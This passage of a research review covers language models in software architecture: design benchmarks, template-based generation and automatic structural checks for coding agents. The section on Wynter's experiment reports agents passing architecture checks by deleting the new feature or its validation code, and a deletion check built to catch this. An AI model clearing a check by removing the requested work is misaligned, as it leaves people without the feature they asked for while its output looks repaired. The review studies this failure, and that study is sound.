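The best results came from ArchView, a system the researchers built for this task, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model judge failed 22.6% of its diagrams for clarity, 85.0% for completeness, and 72.6% for consistency. The paper reports the clarity result as 78% success, although 74.8% of the diagrams only partly met expectations for clarity and 2.5% met them fully. Two of the researchers also rated diagrams for a sample of 22 repositories, and found 18% of ArchView's accurate and 41% partly accurate. Claude Code, running on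 the same model, produced none they rated accurate.

Some of these failures have causes other than poor judgement about architecture. Every system worked from Gemini 2.0 Flash's summary of the code, so anything missing from the summary was likely to be missing from the diagram. The published diagrams are also an imperfect standard. An earlier analysis of the collection they came from found that developers never updated 75% of its diagrams, so a generated diagram could show the current code correctly and still differ from the published one. Sathvika and colleagues also found that the judge was sometimes too strict, rejecting valid simplifications.

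### Scoring a decision by its wording

*ArchBench* is an attempt to give researchers a common set of architecture tasks. Adnan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *ArchBench*, collected five tasks from earlier studies:

- writing the decision and its reasons for a described design problem
- writing serverless functions
- writing services for connected devices
- writing microservices
- finding the code that implements each part of an architecture document

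The paper contains no model scores, which are on a public leaderboard instead. Only the first task directly requires a design decision. It uses 1,000 documents from open-source projects and scores the model's text by its similarity to the original.

Such scores can be misleading. Suppose the shop's developers had recorded the decision "We will send cancellations through a queue". A model that writes "We will not send cancellations through a queue" has decided the opposite, but it shares all seven words of the original and adds one. On a simple word-overlap measure, it scores

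2 × 7 / (7 + 8) ≈ 0.93

out of 1. The answer "The shop calls the warehouse directly", which might be a perfectly good decision, shares no words and scores 0. ArchBench also uses a measure that compares meanings, which should reduce this problem, but a sound decision that differs from the original would still lose marks. Adnan and colleagues acknowledge that these measures may not capture architectural quality, and that the tests used for the code-writing tasks measure whether the code works, not whether its design is good.

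### What developers ask for

In practice, developers seem to use models more as advisers on design than as designers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs in Software Design*, analysed 291 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025, and surveyed 65 practitioners in June 2025. The conversations contained 376 design tasks. Developers began 32% of these tasks by asking for knowledge, 30% by asking for code that followed a design, 24% by asking the model to recommend a solution, and 14% by asking it to check one.

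Questions about the architecture of a whole system made up 14% of the tasks. They took a median of 11 rounds of conversation, and none ended after a single round. Questions about design patterns, which are named solutions to common problems, took a median of two rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that architecture questions take longer because the answer depends on facts about the project that the developer has to supply. The number of rounds doesn't show whether the developer got a good answer.

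Of the 65 people surveyed, 25 valued the models as a better search engine for design questions, and 22 valued them for finding flaws early. The most common complaints were overlong answers (32 people) and code that didn't run (28). Only eight complained that the models depended too heavily on being given the right context, but all eight had more than five years of experience. Some other complaints were about chat interfaces. For example, eleven people had trouble giving the model a project's source files, and one of them noted that uploading lost the folder structure. A coding agent avoids this by reading the repository directly.

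### The case for model-made designs

Some researchers get better designs by dividing the work between several agents. *MAAD* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent sorts the requirements, a second draws the architecture, a third writes the documentation and a fourth checks the result against the requirements. The researchers compared it with MetaGPT, a multi-agent system for writing software, on an educational game about fractions. MAAD identified 21 functional requirements, while MetaGPT listed only five top priorities. MAAD also drew about ten kinds of diagram, compared with MetaGPT's two. The comparison favours MAAD because MetaGPT is mainly meant to produce code.

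MAAD's own checking agent found six mismatches between the design and the requirements when the system used GPT-4o (a rate of 0.188) and ten when it used DeepSeek-R1 (0.313). When the researchers gave the GPT-4o version passages from a standard architecture textbook, its components had clearer boundaries, but the number of mismatches stayed at six. These included a reliance on Adobe Flash, which Adobe has discontinued, and missing support for calculating scores in real time.

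The group's newer study, *Bridging Requirements and Architecture* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026), tested an extended version of MAAD on ten cases with four models. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 produced more detailed designs than the other two. Six practitioners considered the results useful first drafts but wanted people to check the requirements, decide the trade-offs and approve the design. Neither study reports building a system from these designs, so they show that MAAD can produce thorough documents but not that the architectures would work well.

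The evidence that newer models can design a working system is stronger. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of Yang and colleagues' 17 repositories using its own internal architectures, so those designs were at least good enough to produce correct programs. But the tests didn't require the model to weigh running costs against reliability or prepare for later changes. More capable models also may not write better-structured code. Ghimire and Damian cite a study in which they tended to write more bloated code with more dependencies between its parts, and detailed prompts did not prevent this.

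### Why do models choose badly?

A lack of general knowledge is probably not the main problem. Models score about 93% on the multiple-choice questions, and the textbook did not reduce MAAD's mismatches, although that result comes from a single project.

Missing information about the project is a more likely cause. In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers said that the reasons for past decisions often exist only in people's heads. Some teams have an agent pause when it needs such information so that a developer can find the person who knows.

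*Context-Augmented Code Generation* (Dillon and Varanasi, 2026) tested this explanation with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The researchers gave Claude Code eight tasks in a web application and scored how well it followed decisions the team had already made. One task was to add a data export. The team's security rules required the program to log every export, and a logging function existed, but nothing in the code showed that using it was required. Without further information, the agent built an export that worked but left no log. Over all eight tasks, the agent earned 19 of 41 points without further information and 39 with a system that retrieved the team's recorded decisions.

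Dillon and Varanasi work for the company that sells this system. Their second agent also had more than extra information. It wrote a detailed specification first, could ask for advice as it worked, and had 30 minutes per task instead of five. According to the abstract, the agent without the system followed every decision visible in the code, but the detailed results show that it followed 8 of 11. It followed 2 of the 8 decisions that were hidden or only partly visible. Missing information probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it. The experiment also tested only whether an agent follows decisions that people have made, which is easier than making good ones.

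A model could also make bad choices when the goals are unstated, because it has to guess whether cost or reliability matters more to the shop. The hotel experiment supports this only indirectly. Changing the stated priority changed several of ChatGPT's choices, though ChatGPT chose Docker under both priorities. None of these studies tested the effect directly by giving a model the same task with and without stated goals.

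Models also rarely find out how their designs perform in operation. Sahu and colleagues argue that testing designs by simulation or experiment is often too expensive, and sometimes impossible when a choice depends on hardware the team doesn't have. They did not test whether such feedback would improve a model's designs. Their comparison of traffic managers needed only ten machines, so some software choices are cheap enough to test. Researchers have built such a feedback loop for computer hardware in *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), where an agent proposes a design, runs it in a simulator and revises it. The shop could get similar feedback by recording how often the warehouse program was down and how many parcels left after a customer had cancelled. After a few months, the team might be able to use those numbers to choose between a direct call and a queue, but neither a model nor a human architect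 has them on the first day.

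## Can templates fix the structure while a language model writes the rest?

Templates guarantee structure but can't supply rules such as the shop's ownership check, while language models can write such rules but don't guarantee structure. Several research groups have therefore combined the two. What a combination guarantees depends on who writes which part:

| Who writes the design model | Who writes the code | What is guaranteed | What is not |
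|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Fixed generator | If the generator accepts the design model, the code has the structure in the templates | That the design model describes what the developers want |
| Developer | The generator writes classes and function signatures, and a language model fills in the functions | Whatever the language model can't edit stays as the generator wrote it | That the functions work, or use only the parts of the program they should |
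| Developer | Language model, with the design model in its input | Nothing | Structure or behaviour |

These guarantees assume that the templates are correct. The second guarantee also needs a program that inserts the language model's text only where it belongs. *Vibe-driven model-based engineering* (Cabot, 2026) suggests telling agents not to modify generated code, but an agent can break that rule like any other written rule.

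### One class from diagram to working code

*A Hybrid Approach for EMF Code Generation* (He, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) describes such a program, iEcoreGen. It uses the Eclipse Modeling Framework (EMF), which generates Java code from class diagrams. A developer supplies a diagram and a description of the requirements in ordinary language.

In the paper's example, a class `A` holds a list of `B` objects, each with a number, and needs an operation `calcAll()` that adds the numbers up. The diagram contains the operation's name and result type but not how it works. A language model first reads the diagram and the requirements and writes a specification for each operation, including its algorithm, its inputs and output, and the conditions that must hold before and after it runs. EMF's templates then generate the class and copy the specification into a comment. Shortened, the result is:

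```java
public class A extends MinimalEObjectImpl.Container {
    private EList<B> list;
    public EList<B> getList() { ... }

    /** For every B in list, call getVal(). Return the sum. */
    public int calcAll() {
        throw new UnsupportedOperationException();
    }
}
```

iEcoreGen strips out finished functions and other distracting text, adds a list of the methods that `B` offers, and asks the language model to complete `calcAll()` without changing its signature. In the example, the model writes:

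```java
int sum = 0;
for (B b : this.getList()) sum += b.val;
return sum;
```

The compiler rejects this because `val` is private to `B`. iEcoreGen sends the error message back to the model, which can fix the code by calling `b.getVal()` instead. This repeats until the code compiles or the retries run out. After each attempt, an ordinary program merges the completed functions and any new helper functions and imports into the generated file, and keeps the rest of the generator's code.

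The language model therefore can't delete a field or change how two classes are related. But the merge accepts any import, so iEcoreGen doesn't enforce dependency rules. If a system like this generated the shop's routes, the model could still import the data layer inside a function the template had left empty, so the developers would still need an import check.

### Better code, for unclear reasons

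He and colleagues tested iEcoreGen on 20 small systems with 4 to 11 classes and 4 to 12 operations each. They compared it with three simpler methods, in which a language model wrote the whole program as a single Java file. One method supplied only the requirements, another added the class diagram, and the third also returned compiler errors for repair. Five open-weight models from 2025 wrote each system five times with each method. These are the pass@1 results:

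| Model | iEcoreGen | Requirements only | With diagram | With diagram and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 75% | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 71% | 50% | 57% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70% | 34% | 37% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57% | 35% | 45% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50% | 24% | 33% | 39% |

iEcoreGen did best with every model. The paper reports an average improvement of 29%, but that figure includes the two weaker methods. Compared with the strongest alternative, the gain was between 3 and 17 percentage points.

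The templates may not be the reason DeepSeek's pass@1 rose from 58% without them to 75% with the full method. When the researchers removed the step that writes a specification for each operation, pass@1 fell to 32%. Removing the list of related methods, the compression or the repair step also brought it below 58%. Generated EMF code is evidently hard for a language model to work with unless it gets a lot of help. The researchers didn't give the detailed specifications to a model that wrote its own classes, so the experiment can't separate the value of the templates from the value of the specifications.

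The templates also introduced conventions that smaller models didn't always follow. In EMF, for example, the function that reads a true-or-false attribute `X` must be called `isX()`, not `getX()`. Mistral Small's code compiled 89% of the time with iEcoreGen, compared with 99% with the diagram and repair.

The tests are another weakness. The researchers wrote between 15 and 31 test cases per system in ordinary language, and a language model turned them into test code after reading the program under test. They tried to review every failed test, which should catch tests that wrongly reject good code but would miss tests that wrongly accept bad code, because those tests don't fail. None of the tests measured structure, although the single-file programs clearly had less of it.

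Most of the remaining errors were inside the functions. The researchers classified 145 errors in code by DeepSeek and Qwen, and 62 were missing requirements. In one program, the function that publishes a flight never added it to the airline's list of flights. Another 21 errors were incorrect uses of existing operations. In one function, the language model's code looked up a reservation's number by the name "reservationID", but the template had correctly created the attribute as "id". EMF allows lookups by name at runtime, so the compiler couldn't catch the mistake.

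### Checking each function separately

Fixed signatures have another advantage, which is that a developer can check and replace one function without regenerating the others. Golatkar and colleagues calculate how much work this saves. Suppose a program has ten functions, and a language model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently. If it has to rewrite the whole program until all ten are right, it needs

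1 / 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

complete programs on average, or 93 functions. If it rewrites only the functions that fail, it needs 10 / 0.8 = 12.5.

This assumes a check that recognises every wrong function. Suppose instead that a language model does the checking and accepts 30% of the wrong ones. An accepted function is then right with probability

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.93

and all ten are right only about 49% of the time. In their experiments, Golatkar and colleagues didn't check the contracts of their skeletons by machine, so the large saving is a theoretical result. They did measure structural erosion, which fell from 0.66 to 0.56 on one set of programs and from 0.41 to 0.24 on another when agents received the function signatures.

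*Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language with a much stricter check. A person writes only a formal specification, and a conventional translator turns it into empty functions. A language model fills these in and writes proofs that they meet the specification. A verifier, a program that checks proofs, accepts the result or returns errors to the model. This process guarantees the functions' behavior as well as their signatures, but only what the specification covers. If the specification omits the rule that customers may view only their own orders, a function that doesn't enforce it can pass.

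### When the language model writes the design model

A language model can also write the design model and leave all the code to a fixed generator. Developers often write design models in a *domain-specific language* (DSL), a small language for one kind of task. Suppose the shop's DSL describes orders, and each order must belong to exactly one customer. A language model could write that line in several ways:

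```
customer Customer          // breaks the grammar: the colon is missing
customer: Client           // good grammar, but no entity Client exists
customer: many Customer    // valid, but an order has only one customer
customer: Customer         // correct
```

A parser, which checks grammar, rejects the first line. Rejecting the second requires a further check that every name refers to something. The third passes both checks, so the generator will build a database, entities and routes in which one order can belong to several people. The code matches the design, but the design is wrong. However, a reviewer has only one line to find and correct, and the next run of the generator will correct all the files.

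The grammar is no longer much of an obstacle. In *From Text to DSL*, Baber, Hili and colleagues (2026) gave 39 open language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters a DSL's grammar, an example and a short request, such as a website for an ice cream parlour. In the version published in May 2026, 26 of the language models produced at least one valid design model within the allowed number of retries, with help from the parser's error messages. That is two-thirds of the language models, but not necessarily two-thirds of the attempts. The parser also checked for references to types that don't exist, but the paper doesn't report how often it found any.

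Chen, Babikian and Hernández López (2026) measured grammar and consistency separately in *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation*. A design model was consistent if it had correct grammar and also obeyed its language's rules about which elements may exist and how they may be connected. GPT-5.5's flowcharts were all consistent. In a domain-specific language for answering questions about images, which has 17 such rules, all its programs had correct grammar but only 82.9% were consistent.

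Software can prevent some of these errors during generation. One common method blocks every token that would break the grammar. With this method, Llama 3.3 70B made almost no grammar errors in the image DSL, but its consistency fell from 64.8% to 58.2%. Chen and colleagues' method also checks each finished element, such as a connection between two steps. If no continuation could make the design model consistent, the software discards that element and the language model tries again. This raised Llama's consistency to 77.0%. Across six open models and four DSLs, the method gained an average of 8 points over blocking bad grammar alone. It doesn't guarantee consistency, because after 50 failed retries the software goes back to checking only the grammar. It also needs access to the language model's token probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI don't fully provide.

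Another way to avoid format errors is to have the language model write a simpler format. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) describes a system in which the model writes a flat list of objects and a fixed program converts it into EMF's complicated file format. Every file was valid, whichever model wrote the list. But GPT-4o's elements had the right meaning only about 93% of the time, and the conversion can't correct the others.

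### Errors between files and between classes

A real design model can be spread over many files that refer to each other. *Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation* (Chand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies one at BMW's finance business, where a generator turns descriptions of finance products into Java and TypeScript. A single change, such as adding an attribute, can require edits in several layers and new imports. The researchers trained two small language models, with about 7 billion parameters each, on 774 such changes and tested them on 105 others.

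After training, the better model put every file in the right folder. Its output matched the expected files exactly in 65.7% of the tests, up from 37.1% before training. The researchers then ran the generator on 20 of the model's outputs. It accepted all 12 that created a new market or deleted something, but 2 of the 8 that added something failed. One used an attribute type that the generator didn't recognize, and the other put an unnecessary attribute in a layer where the rules forbid it. Fixing each one meant changing a single line. The generator could report these faults because they broke its rules, but it would have accepted a type that exists but is wrong for the product.

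Language models are especially weak at relationships between classes. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models on drawing class diagrams for 13 systems. Adding rules to the prompt, based on a catalogue of errors, raised the average score by 4 points, but relationships remained the worst part of the diagrams. A made-up relationship looks plausible in a diagram, and the generator then builds it into the code.

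### Is a design model better guidance than generated code?

In the remaining arrangement, the language model writes all the code and the design model only guides it. *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* (Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck, 2026) tested this in early 2026 on eight business systems. A template-based generator had already turned each design model into an old-fashioned Java desktop program. Coding agents then had to produce a modern web application from a written description and either that program or the design model.

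The generator also supplies tests that check whether the classes, relationships and state changes match the design model. The models named in the table wrote the applications, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the tests every time.

| Model writing the code | Input besides the description | Tests passed | Projects that passed every test | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Generated program | 99.5% | 5 of 8 | $119 |
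| Kimi K2.5 | Generated program | 65.8% | 3 of 8 | $62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Design model | 96.3% | 3 of 8 | $37 |

Calamo and colleagues conclude that a design model can guide an agent better than the code generated from it. They suggest that the important details are easy to find in the design model but hard to find in the generated program, where a weaker language model misses them. This is plausible for Kimi K2.5, and the design model was also cheaper to use. But two of the eight projects account for much of the gap, and each project ran only once with each input. The agents also adapted the tests to each new application, so one banking project had 64 tests in one run and 57 in the other. The agents could repair the code after failed tests, and the scores are from the final attempt.

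No run used the description alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent gains from having a design model. The experiment also never had Sonnet work from the design model instead of the program, so the advantage may not apply to stronger models. Across all the runs, the agents did worst on tests of how many objects may take part in a relationship, passing 79% of them. Rahmanian and colleagues found a similar weakness when models drew the diagrams.

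### Are formal design models worth their cost?

Cabot argues that design models should stay at the centre of software development, whoever writes them. Templates then turn the design model into code, and the same input always gives the same result. Many projects share the same templates, so testing them exhaustively is worth the effort. People can also review a design model before any code exists.

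Templates always produce the same code from the same design model. This follows from how templates work, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. But a language model can turn the same request into two different design models, so a team that wants repeatable results has to keep the approved one and generate code from it.

Little evidence yet supports the claim that people can check a design model more easily than code. At BMW, four experienced developers gave the trained model's output an average of 4.5 out of 5, but they didn't review equivalent Java code for comparison. The time savings for BMW's developers are estimates, ranging from 40% to 80% for a small market, though one developer expected only 5% to 10% for a large one.

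The case against formal design models rests largely on experience. Böckeler (2025), who worked on several projects that used them, writes in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* that the approach never became common for business software because it created too much overhead and too many constraints. Language models remove some of that burden, since they accept ordinary language and nobody has to build a generator. But developers lose determinism and the tools that help them write a complete and valid design. When Böckeler generated code several times from one written specification, the results differed, even though the specification covered only a single file. Böckeler worries that treating such specifications as the source of a program could combine the inflexibility of formal models with the unpredictability of language models.

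The two positions partly overlap. Cabot accepts that design models have become complex and expensive to write, and would let a language model write code for a platform that has no code generator or for the look of a web page. A team could generate the core of its system from templates and leave the visual design to an agent.

The effort needed to write a good design model is the least studied part of the debate. Calamo and colleagues believe that this difficulty is the main reason the approach declined, and that fewer and fewer professionals can write such models. Their experiment doesn't count this effort. The eight systems were teaching cases that more than 100 students a year had worked on for over ten years, and teachers had refined the descriptions until each led clearly to one design. The $37 in the table covers only the agents, not this earlier work.

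## Do automatic checks make agents keep to the rules?

A template fixes part of the structure before a language model writes anything. Where no template applies, a team can have the harness run a structural check, such as the shop's import check, after each edit. The harness adds a description of any violation, called a finding, to the agent's input. The agent then edits the code again, and this repeats until the check passes or the agent runs out of attempts. Unlike a rule in a context file, a finding arrives right after the mistake, and the harness can refuse the change until the check passes.

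The wording of the finding matters. A message like "contract shop-layers broken" leaves the agent to work out what to do. For the route that reads the database directly, the shop's developers could write this instead:

```
shop/routes/orders.py, line 4: imports shop.data.orders
Rule:   routes may import only services and entities.
Reason: shop/services/orders.py checks who may view an order.
Repair: call a service function. If none fits, add one to
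        shop/services/orders.py. Keep the route and what it does.
```

The message gives the location, the rule and the goal of the repair, but not the corrected code.

In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), Böckeler describes using messages of this kind while agents rebuilt an internal dashboard. About halfway through, Böckeler added rules for imports between the layers. The agent broke them a handful of times and corrected itself after each finding. For limits on things like file length, the messages allowed the agent to raise the limit slightly if restructuring the code made no sense. The only limit the agent often raised was the one on function complexity, and Böckeler later noticed that this check had no such message. These are one developer's observations, with no comparison group.

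### Repairing planted violations

A controlled experiment from November 2026 gives better evidence. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, prepared 30 pull requests (proposed changes) for ten open-source projects in C++, Rust, Python, TypeScript and Java. Each one added a small feature. Five were correct, and the other 25 contained 31 planted defects:

- Three had a fault visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function with callers left behind.
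- Eight broke a convention, such as a ban on console output in service code.
- Nine broke an architecture rule. In one, for example, the data layer imported a web route.
- Five combined two or three defects.

Claude Code worked on every pull request five times in each of two conditions, with three models. In one, it worked alone and was told to review the change against the project's conventions and structure and fix any problems. In the other, it was told to fix the findings of CodeAssure, a commercial checker configured with each project's rules. Each finding gave a location and a repair goal, and Claude Code could try a second time if any findings remained.

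A run counted as repaired only if all its planted defects were gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there. Each row covers 125 runs per condition:

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Feature removed alone | Feature removed with findings | Cost per run, alone / with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 runs | 7 runs | $0.18 / $0.42 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 runs | 2 runs | $0.06 / $0.17 |
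| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 runs | 0 runs | $0.91 / $1.73 |

The gains are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each model). Given findings, Sonnet repaired twice as many runs as Fable did without them, at about a fifth of the cost.

Agents had little need for findings when the fault was visible in the code. On a score that doesn't require the code to compile, the models without findings repaired 14 or 15 of the 15 runs with visible faults. With findings, Sonnet and Fable repaired all 15, but Haiku repaired only 11. On architecture rules, findings raised Haiku's score from 5 of 45 runs to 35, Sonnet's from 19 to 41 and Fable's from 13 to all 45. Wynter concludes that models differ more in discovering rules than in repairing violations. That fits Haiku better than the larger models, because Sonnet and Fable without findings removed the architecture violation in 36 and 37 of the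 45 runs, though often by deleting the feature.

### Deleting the feature to clear the violation

Suppose a pull request adds a sales report to the shop, using a new route file that imports `shop.data`. An agent can make the import check pass either by moving the query behind a service function or by deleting the file.

Fable alone removed the feature in 44 of its 125 runs. If Wynter had counted only whether the defect was gone, Fable alone would have scored 80% instead of 45%, higher than Sonnet's 72%. Wynter suggests that a more capable agent may be more willing to take drastic action, but did not test this.

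CodeAssure tries to prevent such deletions by also reporting when a file that the pull request added has disappeared. When Wynter repeated the runs with that check turned off, Haiku removed the feature in 19 runs, Sonnet in 29 and Fable in 17. The repair rates fell to 54%, 70% and 85%, respectively. The fall was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Fable. With findings about the rules alone, Sonnet deleted features about as often as it did without any findings, and Haiku deleted them more often.

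The deletion check detects only the deletion of whole files. In two Python pull requests, one layer broke the rules by importing another to validate data. Some agents removed the import by deleting the validation code but kept the rest of the file. Across all conditions, 21 apparent repairs did this, and Wynter found them only by reading the changes. A behavioural test of the new feature could catch both kinds of deletion, so a team that sends structural findings to an agent should run such tests in the same loop.

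An incomplete finding can also make an agent do worse, which explains Haiku's lower score on visible faults. One pull request broke four calls to the same function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, though it had fixed all four in every run without the checker.

### What Wynter's experiment compares

Wynter works for CodeAssure Labs, the company that sells the checker. The scoring program does not use the checker, and its rules were finished before any agent ran, to limit bias. The outcome of every run is public, so outsiders can recompute the statistics. To rescore the runs, they would need the agents' changes, which are available only under a confidentiality agreement.

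The agents had no build tools, so they couldn't compile their code or run tests. Of the 851 apparent repairs that Wynter later built, 50 did not compile, all of them in Rust or C++. A normal harness would have returned the compiler errors to the agent.

The instructions also differed: agents working alone were asked broadly to review the change, while agents with CodeAssure were given a list of things to fix. On the five correct pull requests, agents working alone made unnecessary code edits in 64% to 100% of their runs, depending on the model, and Fable deleted the feature in the remaining 20% of its runs. With CodeAssure, which reported nothing, no agent changed any code. This may be weak evidence about the checker, since an agent told to fix findings has nothing to do when there are none.

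The biggest difference between the conditions was that the checker had all the rules, while the agents working alone had to infer most of them. Four of the ten projects came with instruction files, and some of these mentioned a rule that a planted defect broke. But no group of agents received a complete written list of the rules without the checker. The experiment therefore shows that giving agents a finding and its location works much better than leaving them to guess the rule, but not that it works better than writing the same rule in `AGENTS.md`.

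The comparisons with other tools have the same limit, because those tools were not set up with the rules. GitHub Copilot's code review had no custom instructions containing them, and with its comments Haiku repaired 32% of its runs and Sonnet 46%. Nine free analysis tools in their standard configurations together detected 8 of the 31 defects. Several of them accept custom rules, but someone would have to write those first.

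### Turning a context file into checks

Many teams already keep their rules in a context file. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns such a file into checks. The system first records the headings above each rule, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model then rewrites the rule as a complete sentence and sorts it into one of four groups: commands, code patterns, architecture rules that a program can test, and design principles that need judgement. For each rule in the first three groups, Claude Code writes a small Python program that developers can read and correct.

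Those programs run without a language model. If the file bans the command `npm run compile`, a wrapper around `npm` blocks it and shows the agent the rule. For the shop's rule against importing `shop.data` in `shop/routes/`, ContextCov would build a graph of all imports and check it for a forbidden connection.

Sharma tested the system with GPT-5.2 on 300 bug fixes in 12 Python repositories. A language model wrote the context files, using the projects' contributor guides and settings. Every agent had the context file in its input. Some got no further feedback, some got up to five rounds of comments from Claude Opus 4.5 as a reviewer, and some got up to five rounds of findings from the checks.

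| Feedback | Final changes without a violation | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Language model reviewer | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

Every agent in this experiment had the same written rules, so it provides the comparison missing from Wynter's. But the checks also produced the scores, which favours the one group of agents that could correct its code until those checks passed. The checks were also sometimes wrong. Sharma had people examine 384 of the violations the checks reported in the repositories' existing code, and 82.8% were real.

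The reviewer's 50.3% may not be comparable with the other two figures. The paper gives identical results for the automatic checks and the reviewer on these changes (151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations). The two methods disagreed widely on the other agents' changes, so one set of numbers may be in the wrong place.

The checks did not make agents worse at fixing bugs. They may have helped, since agents fixed 22 bugs only with the checks and 9 only without any feedback (p = 0.031). But Sharma made three such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and this result would miss the threshold of 0.017 that a strict correction sets.

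By the end, no violations of the architecture rules remained in the changes made with the checks. But only 158 of the 788 checks covered architecture rules that a program can test, and Sharma doesn't report how often the other agents broke those rules.

ContextCov interprets unclear rules strictly. It treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on three similar tools in the whole repository, even if the team meant only one directory. Sharma argues that false alarms will push teams to write more precise rules. Strict checks also work poorly for rules that describe a goal, because the existing code already breaks them. In the 12 repositories, the checks reported 5,435 possible violations in code that the agents hadn't touched. Teams can avoid most of these alarms by running the checks only on new changes, which ContextCov allows.

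### Checking that planned parts exist

Most of these rules forbid something, so the checks can't detect missing parts. Canedo's automatic checker, for example, hardly penalised programs without an event bus. *CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write checks for the parts it plans to build.

The agent splits a new feature into smaller requirements. For each one, it plans a chain of functions and looks in the repository for evidence that each link fits the existing design. For a feature that lets customers cancel orders in the shop, the chain might run from a route to `cancel_order` in the services and then to `save_order` in the data layer. CodeSpec turns this chain into architecture checks, which test that each function exists, calls the next and passes the order number along. It also writes behaviour checks for results, unusual inputs and state changes. The agent then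 works until both kinds of check pass or it reaches its limit.

Wang and colleagues tested CodeSpec with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in July 2026, on 200 features that each need about 800 lines of code. The model passed an average of 49.9% of the tests with CodeSpec, 43.4% with Mini-SWE-Agent and 46.1% with RTADev, a system that plans the architecture in ordinary text. It completed 28 features with CodeSpec, 25 with Mini-SWE-Agent and 26 with RTADev. On the 100-task version of the benchmark, Mini-SWE-Agent completed 24 features and CodeSpec 17, although Wang and colleagues write that CodeSpec completed the most.

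On 30 of the tasks, the researchers also tested each kind of check separately:

| Checks | Average tests passed |
|---|---|
| None | 62.6% |
| Architecture only | 64.0% |
| Behaviour only | 66.6% |
| Both | 70.7% |

Each average has a standard error of five to six points, so the order could easily differ on other tasks. If the figures are right, architecture checks alone added little.

Checks may matter more in long sessions. An agent given the same plan as text instead of checks did about as well on short tasks, but scored 14 points lower in sessions of more than 200 turns. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to agents overlooking parts of a long text. This comparison also used only the 30 tasks, divided into groups by length.

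In CodeSpec, the agent writes the plan, so the checks test only whether it carried out its own design. They don't enforce an architecture that a team has prescribed. If the agent planned a route that reads the shop's database directly, the architecture checks would require the code to do that, even if the team's architecture forbade it.

*ArchGuard-APR* (Feiz Deilami, 2026) describes a bug-repair system that compares each change with a reviewed list of permitted dependencies written by people. In a small trial from October 2026, GPT-5.4 attempted each of two bugs in one Python project twice, once with information about the architecture and once without. The system rejected all four changes as invalid before testing their behaviour or their architecture. Two further attempts, on another project, failed before they reached the model. The architecture information raised the total input from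 7,821 to 27,610 tokens. The agent never received a finding about a dependency, so the trial can't show whether such findings help. Feiz Deilami claims only that the system's parts can be connected.

### A product built inside fixed layers

The largest reported use of structural checks with agents is in OpenAI's million-line product. According to the company's February 2026 account, its coding agent Codex wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. Each business area has the same six layers: types, configuration, data access, services, runtime and user interface. Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Shared functions such as login enter through a single interface.

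Structural tests and custom linters, which search source code for forbidden patterns, enforce these rules. Codex wrote the linters too, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the violation. Other checks limit file size and enforce naming conventions. OpenAI argues that human teams can usually postpone such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early.

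The checks did not keep the code clean on their own. Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, and the engineers at first spent every Friday tidying up. They then wrote down principles, such as using shared packages instead of writing new helper functions. Agents now search regularly for code that deviates from these principles and propose corrections, most of which take less than a minute to review. This regular clean-up can catch problems that import rules for strict layers can't detect, such as duplicated helper functions.

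This is OpenAI's account of its own product, with no control group. OpenAI doesn't report how often agents broke the rules, and it says it doesn't know how coherent the architecture will remain over several years.

On Martin Fowler's website, Böckeler points out that OpenAI benefits if people believe AI can maintain code. Böckeler also finds no verification that the product behaves correctly. That criticism is a little too strong, because OpenAI describes agents starting the application, reproducing a bug in a browser and testing the fix. But OpenAI gives no results showing how reliably they do this.

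Böckeler also doubts that every older project can adopt the method. An older project's code may be so inconsistent that a new check produces more alerts than the team can handle. OpenAI's team started with a new repository and still worked on its tools and rules for five months.

### Rules that need judgement

The agents that built Böckeler's dashboard learned to keep to the import rules, but the code still had design problems. A review by Claude Opus 4.7 found three almost identical route files, and login code in a component that was only supposed to connect the others. An earlier change to how users choose a date range had required edits to more than 40 files. Import rules can't detect any of these problems. A second review found an issue that the first had missed.

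In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), a case study of a 717,000-line program, repeated reviews also kept finding faults. After a large restructuring, an agent compared the code with a fixed specification 17 times and made 116 corrections. The first three rounds led to 10, 12 and 9 corrections, and the fourth to 21. Either the earlier rounds had missed faults or the corrections had introduced new ones. Nobody reviewed the code by hand, so the number of correct repairs is unknown.

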